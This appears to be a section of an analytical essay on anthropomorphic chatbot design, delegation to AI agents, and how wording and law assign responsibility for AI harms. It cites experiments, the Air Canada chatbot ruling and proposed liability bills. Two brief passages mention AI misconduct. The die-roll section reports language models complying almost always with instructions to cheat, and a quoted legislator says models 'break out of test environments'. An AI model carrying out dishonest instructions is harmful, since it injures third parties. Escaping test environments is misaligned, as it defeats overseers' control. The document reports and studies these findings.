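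If Reeves and Nass were right, removing a chatbot's name and its use of "I" would weaken people's social responses without ending them. Designers would then have reason to plan for these responses, but not necessarily to encourage them by adding a face. People can also be polite to a computer without thinking it morally responsible for anything. The effect may also fade as a technology becomes familiar. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023), Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment and found that participants no longer treated the computer as if it were human.

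Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing Machines*, defend anthropomorphism as a design feature that developers can adjust to users' goals. They complain that research on language models has concentrated on risks such as misplaced trust and given designers little guidance. In their account, designers supply human-like cues and users respond by projecting human qualities onto the system. The cues may be perceptual, such as an avatar's face; linguistic, such as "I" or "please"; behavioural, such as drawing up a travel itinerary; or cognitive, such as apparent reasoning or doubt. They advise designers to match the overall strength of the cues to the system's competence, because people feel uneasy when a lifelike appearance leads them to expect more than the software can do. They point to benefits in education, medical consultations, psychiatry and legal advice.

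Xiao and colleagues do not recommend making systems as human-like as possible, and they want designers to signal clearly that the system is not human. But matching human-like cues to competence only helps people judge what a system can do. This approach would justify strong cues for a very competent assistant, whose users could still be unsure whether they, the operator or the developer should answer for a mistake. Xiao and colleagues also accept that cognitive cues can make a system seem to deliberate when it does not, which is close to what Shneiderman means by deceiving users.

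### Assistants that can object

Amanda Askell, the philosopher who leads Anthropic's work on the character of its chatbot Claude, gives a moral reason for building something other than a tool. In the December 2025 *New York Times* article that quoted Shneiderman, she said that a tool does not object to a bad request. An assistant with values of its own might refuse, or at least argue.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's account of how it wants Claude to behave, compares Claude to a person who has good values and is also extremely good at their job. Anthropic said in a statement to Fortune (2026) that models need to understand the reasons for good behaviour to exercise judgement in new situations, instead of following rules mechanically. Askell applies the idea to flattery as well as harm. She told Axios (*How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"*, 2026) that a chatbot can show care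 by telling people something that is hard to hear.

Some tools do refuse, as Shneiderman's self-cleaning oven does when its interlock keeps the door shut. But an engineer has to foresee a danger before building an interlock, and nobody can list every harmful request a person might make of a language model. Askell's argument is strong for those unforeseen cases. However, it supports giving software judgement more than giving it a personality, since software could refuse for good reasons and still use Shneiderman's wording, with the company's name in place of "I". The harder question is whether developers can train reliable judgement into a model without also giving it a human-like character.

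Training a model in judgement may also affect its maker's legal responsibility. Lawfare suggests that if Claude caused harm, Anthropic could argue that teaching it values was the most reasonable precaution, because no rulebook can anticipate every danger. Anthropic would still be the defendant, but an injured person might find it harder to prove that it had been careless.

### What the adoption figures show

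Shneiderman's 1997 forecasts about natural language and social interfaces look even weaker given 2026 figures. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). ChatGPT had 100 million in 2023, according to Tech.eu.

Products close to Maes's idea of a software agent have also reached the mass market. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026 and opened them on 2 December to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send e-mail and make purchases on their own initiative, through whatever accounts the user connects (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, December 2026). One competitor is Muse, Meta's personal agent. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI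 strategy*, October 2026).

These figures show demand, but they don't show that the products are safe or that anybody is accountable for what they do. They also don't show how much of the demand is for conversation, since many people may use ChatGPT because it is good at writing and programming, and merely tolerate its personality. Some of the use may itself be a problem. Hindi warns that people can come to rely too much on chatbots that present themselves as companions. In 1997, Maes defended agents only in cases where mistakes did little harm. The new personal agents go beyond those cases, because an unwanted purchase or a badly judged e-mail can do much more harm than a wrong web page.

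### Maes's later concerns

In the 1995 *Wired* interview, parts of which Elon University preserves, Maes predicted that people would question who is responsible for an agent's actions, for example when it buys something its owner doesn't want. But she was convinced that people wouldn't be able to live without agents. Rogers returned to this remark in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?* (2025), after calling her for *WIRED* that January and finding her as optimistic as ever. But in a passage that MIT News quotes, she criticized engineers for optimizing the systems from an engineering point of view and "not at all" for human-design issues. Shneiderman had made much the same complaint about AI researchers in 1997.

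She also co-wrote two 2025 studies of how chatbots affect their users. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomized trial with 981 people. The eleven researchers, four of whom worked at OpenAI, asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, emotionally engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

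People who used either voice ended the trial slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those who typed, when daily use was equal. These advantages faded with longer use, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialized less with other people than heavy users of text. Fang and colleagues concluded that more human-like design does not necessarily lead to worse outcomes.

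This is evidence against a simple version of Shneiderman's case, but everyone in the trial used a human-like chatbot. The text version was ordinary ChatGPT, and the researchers' automated classifiers rated 47% of its messages as empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. Comparing people at equal use also leaves out any harm from extra use that the voices encouraged. People spent about six minutes a day with the engaging voice and just over four with text.

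Across all the conditions, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end, even after the researchers allowed for their initial scores. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so increasing loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot more. They also had no group without a chatbot, so they could not tell whether using one was better or worse than not using one. Among heavy users, those who discussed non-personal topics became more dependent than those who had open-ended conversations, a result relevant to delegation as well as companionship. Fang and colleagues suggest future research on whether such people increasingly rely on AI to make decisions and solve problems.

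Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, studied people who delegated some of their writing. Over four months, 54 participants wrote essays in three sessions, 18 with ChatGPT, 18 with a search engine and 18 without tools. Electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical signals at the scalp, showed that the ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, meaning statistical links between signals at different electrodes. Its members also felt the least ownership of their essays and had difficulty quoting from them minutes later. By the third session they were mostly copying and pasting.

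In a fourth session, 18 participants changed conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT now wrote unaided and showed reduced connectivity in two frequency bands, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpreted as a sign of under-engagement. They call the possible long-term harm of relying on AI "cognitive debt".

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* that the study was too small for these conclusions. They calculate that it needed about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That is a demanding standard, but even the more usual 80% would probably require more than the study's 54. They also object that the EEG analysis counted connections that were stronger in one group than another, which does not measure any group's overall connection strength. No participants in the fourth session returned to a familiar topic with the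 same tool, so practice could explain some of the changes. The search-engine group also quoted its essays about as well as the group without tools, which counts against the idea that the harm increases steadily with outside help.

If the findings on memory hold up, they limit how far the car-repair analogy applies. Maes did not want to learn about engines, and a mechanic was always available. A student usually writes an essay to learn, so delegating the writing can defeat its purpose. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students' use of generative AI, raises the possibility that people who delegate a task get worse at it and then need to delegate more. Losing the skill would also weaken Maes's own condition of understanding, because someone who can no longer do a task may be unable to tell whether an agent has done it well.

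The result on ownership seems to support Shneiderman's claim that users want to feel they did the job themselves. But the experiment did not vary how human-like ChatGPT was, so it provides little evidence about the effects of giving an assistant a name or having it say "I". Stanković and colleagues add that the interviews asked about authorship, and that people who felt less ownership may have written less of the essay. A student who hands in such an essay must still answer to the teacher for it, even if little of it feels like their own work.

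## Does the idea of an AI agent weaken human responsibility?

Arguments about agents and responsibility often run together three claims that need different evidence:

- Agent language changes whom observers blame when something goes wrong.
- Delegating a task to software changes how the person who delegates behaves.
- Agent language or delegation changes who has to answer in practice, for instance by paying damages.

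*Rethinking personhood and agency* (2026) warns that users may excuse a harmful result by saying that "the system decided", may feel less responsible for it, and may follow a machine's advice without checking it. *Owning what one did not make* (2026), a theoretical paper about creative work with AI, distinguishes more carefully between a user's feeling of answerability, the responsibility the user really has, and the blame that other people assign. For example, a publisher who feels that the software wrote a text still has the same duty to check it.

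### Wording and blame

In October 2018 Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait generated by a machine-learning program, for $432,500. Obvious, the Paris collective that had selected and printed the image, told reporters that an artificial intelligence had managed to create art. Obvious kept all the money and paid nothing to Robbie Barrat, the 19-year-old whose code it had apparently reused.

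In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Epstein, Levine and colleagues based an experiment on the case. About 320 people read a story about a similar artwork. The story described the AI either as a tool that a human artist used or as an artist in its own right. The work either sold at a prestigious auction house or broke copyright law and led to a fine. Participants rated how responsible the AI and several people were, including the artist who had used it and the technologist who had created the learning algorithm.

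Agent wording made people hold the AI more responsible, as Shneiderman would expect. It also made them hold the artist less responsible and the technologist more responsible. If the two groups were about equal in size, the test statistics imply small to moderate shifts of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. The shifts were larger when participants divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the people involved, with about 0.6 standard deviations less for the artist and 0.5 more for the technologist. These effects did not clearly differ between good and bad outcomes.

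In this experiment, agent language moved blame from the user to the maker. Epstein and colleagues had considered the prediction that a more human-like AI would make everyone involved seem less responsible, and the technologist's ratings contradict it. But the technologist was one person in a story about art, and people may judge a company that sells a product differently.

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, studied how wording affects the responsibility people assign to an AI and the company that made it. They built on an older finding about human accidents. Readers blamed a woman more, and thought she should pay more, when they read that she "toppled the candle" than when they read that "the candle toppled" as she reached for a napkin. Petersen and Almor wrote two versions of a story about "Dr. A.I.",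 a medical chatbot whose dangerous advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "tried" to give accurate advice based on what it "knew", but made an error. In the other version, a company had designed it to give accurate advice, but it generated a dangerous recommendation.

The 122 students in the analysis rated each party from 1 to 100. Their average ratings hardly depended on the wording:

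| Party | Agent wording | Instrument wording |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 72 | 69 |
| AI | 50 | 49 |
| Patients | 43 | 42 |

Petersen and Almor thought these averages were uninformative because the ratings clustered at a few values, so they fitted a statistical model that included each student's experience with AI. On their reading, agent wording increased the responsibility assigned to the AI only among students with little AI experience. It reduced the responsibility assigned to the company, mainly among students with more experience, and had no significant effect on the responsibility assigned to the patients.

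The result for the company is fragile. In this kind of model, the main coefficient for wording describes people at zero on the experience scale rather than the average participant, and the plain averages differ slightly in the opposite direction. Both versions also ended with the families preparing to sue the company, which may have kept readers' attention on the company regardless of the wording.

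Ratings of the AI's responsibility varied far more between students than between the two wordings. Sixteen students gave the AI no responsibility, while eleven gave it the maximum. The quarter with the least experience of AI gave it an average of 60, compared with 34 among the quarter with the most. But experience had almost no correlation with how much students blamed the company, so the less experienced students blamed the AI more without blaming the company less.

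Epstein and colleagues summarize two earlier experiments on cars that are closer to Shneiderman's worry about design. Waytz and his co-workers put people through an unavoidable crash in a driving simulator, using an ordinary car, a self-driving car, or a self-driving car with a human name and voice. People trusted the car more when it seemed more human-like, and the human traits also affected how they assigned responsibility and punishment for its mistakes. Gill found that people considered it more permissible for a self-driving car to harm a pedestrian than for a human driver to do so, because they attributed responsibility to the car. This supports the fear that people can shift blame to a machine, but Gill compared a machine with a person, so the result concerns automation and not human-like design.

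Using AI does not seem to excuse the user. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* reports an experiment with 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants judged someone who had produced harmful text with an ordinary language model, with a model personalized on that person's own writing, or without AI. The type of model made no significant difference to how much they blamed the user, with a partial exception in China. British participants blamed users more for using either model than for using none.

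Wording can therefore change whom people blame, but there is only weak support for Shneiderman's prediction that the humans will disappear from view. In the clearest effect so far, people blamed the user less and the maker more. None of these researchers compared a chatbot that uses "I" with one that uses Shneiderman's sentence naming the company, although the experiment would be cheap.

### Delegation and dishonesty

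The evidence that delegation changes behaviour is stronger. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a standard test of cheating. A participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and earns that many cents. Over ten rolls, an honest person earns about 35 cents, while someone who always reports a six earns 60.

In the first study, Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine to report for them in one of three ways. The second study, with 801 people, gave those in the machine conditions a choice between delegating and reporting the rolls themselves. Honesty was almost the same in both studies:

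| Method of reporting | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | Told the machine which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| Broad goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

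Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" has to spell out the lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to specify how the machine should achieve it. The researchers did not expect the drop from 95% to 75%, since explicit rules leave no room for such deniability. Delegation itself may have made cheating a little easier.

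The last figure in the table probably exaggerates the effect of broad goals. The dial had seven positions, and only the one at the "accuracy" end counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would have had about a 14% chance of being counted as honest. The labels also offered profit as a legitimate aim. Köbis and colleagues partly answered both objections by showing that the main results held when they analysed the average number reported instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest, and when they changed the labels to refer only to profit. The order of the four conditions is therefore more reliable than the size of the gap between them.

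When participants could choose whether to delegate, about half did, however they could instruct the machine. The researchers had predicted that more people would delegate when the instructions could be vague. So there is no sign that people sought out a machine that would let them cheat with a clear conscience, but many used the opportunity once they had it.

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, both for a human agent and for a language model. By the participants' own classification, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, which was similar to the share under explicit rules. The researchers found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. When told to cheat fully, the language models nearly always complied, but about half of the human agents refused, even though they would have earned more by complying. Prohibitions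 written for the specific task reduced the models' compliance but usually did not end it. The four models, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may refuse more often. A fourth study repeated the test in a more realistic setting, where people could evade tax on money they had already earned.

These results support Shneiderman's view that people behave more responsibly when they must specify what a system will do, but they cast some doubt on the visible controls he recommends. The condition with the most cheating used such a control, a dial, while the condition most like talking to an assistant produced much less cheating. A control marked with an outcome can hide the means of reaching it, just as a conversation can. Kasbah's form was more like the explicit rules, because the owner had to state the terms of the sale, including a minimum price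 and a deadline.

The die-roll experiments do not test human-like design, because Köbis and colleagues varied how people gave instructions, not whether the machine had a name, a face or a personality. The human agents' refusals also fit Askell's argument for assistants that can object.

People delegate their dishonesty to other people too. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) cites an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which participants could choose a human agent to divide money for them. They tended to pick the agents who gave the least away. The 2022 paper itself reports a benefit from delegating to artificial agents, in a game where a group must contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. Delegation may help here because it commits people to a plan before they are tempted to abandon it.

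*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025) also found little harm from delegation itself. When participants could secretly let a language model decide for them, they did so about 41% of the time, yet the payoff score was 0.71, compared with 0.69 among people who knew they were dealing with a human. This is compatible with the die-roll findings because the die-roll task pays people to lie, whereas these games measure cooperation. Whether delegation makes people behave worse depends on what they stand to gain and how much they can leave unsaid in their instructions.

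### Who has to pay

Legal responsibility does not follow automatically from blame or from behaviour. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for them within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for flights between Vancouver and Toronto, applied within a week of booking, and spent months exchanging e-mails with the airline. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot's answer was misleading, but Moffatt did not get the refund.

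British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The airline did not explain its reasoning, so the tribunal member, Rivers (2024), interpreted the argument in his own words as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this a remarkable submission. He held that the chatbot was simply part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for all the information there.

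Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the wrong information and lost money as a result. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

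Air Canada's argument would have been weak even if a person had given the advice. A company is generally liable for what its employees tell customers in the course of their work, and in law an agent usually acts for someone else, who must answer for what the agent does. Classing the chatbot with "agents" and "servants" therefore gave the airline no obvious way to avoid liability.

The decision has limited weight as a precedent. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court, but considers it a useful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treats it as a small extension of earlier law on pre-programmed automated tools. Air Canada did not explain how the chatbot worked or provide the contract terms it relied on, so a better-prepared company might do better. Rivers also did not need to consider who had built the software.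 And one customer's success does not show how many others blamed the chatbot and gave up. Such a shift in blame could affect accountability without any change in the law.

US Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a discussion draft of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If a personal agent damaged a stranger's computer system while running an errand, the stranger could then seek compensation from the company that developed the model.

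Such a rule has to define whose intentions count, because an action may surprise the developer but be exactly what the user wanted. Protecting third parties also does not settle what happens when the agent wastes its own user's money. The draft is not law, and Hashim and colleagues report that most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

### "The system decided" and "it's only a tool"

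A Brookings commentary gives the fullest argument that agent language matters for policy. It distinguishes a system's output from an institution's decision to use it. If software scores applications for benefits and an office rejects everyone below a certain score, people chose the training data, the threshold and how to use the score. Saying that the AI "decided" merges these choices into one event with no human author. Brookings recommends that statutes keep "decide" for people and institutions and use verbs such as "score", "rank" and "classify" for software. A rule could specify which contractor uses which developer's face-matching program, and at what threshold, instead of saying "AI verifies identity". Brookings expects such precision to help only slightly, and notes that many state laws already name who must test and monitor systems.

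This advice works well for a benefits office, where somebody chooses to act on a score, but it fits AI agents less well. If an agent misreads a request and sends a confidential file to the wrong person, there may be no point at which a person decided to use its output. Writing that the user or the company "decided" to send the file would attribute a choice to someone who never made it. The accurate description is that the agent sent the file, which leaves open who should answer for it.

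People can also describe AI as an agent and still hold companies legally responsible for it. Rivers wrote that the chatbot "suggested" a late application, and he still ordered the airline to pay. In her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complained that companies' models "break out of test environments", and she proposed civil penalties for violations of the new safety rules. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would clarify developers' liability when their "agents" cause harm.

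Calling AI a tool also carries a risk, because people usually hold the user of a tool responsible for what it does. The experiment by Epstein and colleagues supports this concern. Participants assigned more responsibility to the artist and less to the technologist when the AI was described as a tool. The same shift could be unfair to the user of a personal agent. If somebody asks for a cheap hotel and gets a non-refundable booking in the wrong city, they could be described as having used a tool badly or as having received a defective service. A company that prefers the first description can cite Shneiderman's claim that supertools stay under their users' control, or Maes's view that people should take responsibility for software running on their behalf. Whether it is fair to hold the user responsible depends on how much control they had.

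Legislators can guard against this by assigning liability directly. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill that Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) criticizes, would classify AI systems as products and make developers liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, treats the developer as the manufacturer of its model unless someone else alters it substantially and unforeseeably. Developers, distributors and deployers could share liability according to what each contributed to the harm. The institute's companion bill on catastrophic harm would hold developers liable without proof of carelessness, a standard called strict liability, and would exempt end users.

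These bills describe AI as a product, while the SAFE AI Act draft concerns the actions of models, but all of them place liability on the developer. The sentence "Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer the wrong deadline" also describes the chatbot as an agent, and readers can still tell which company to sue.
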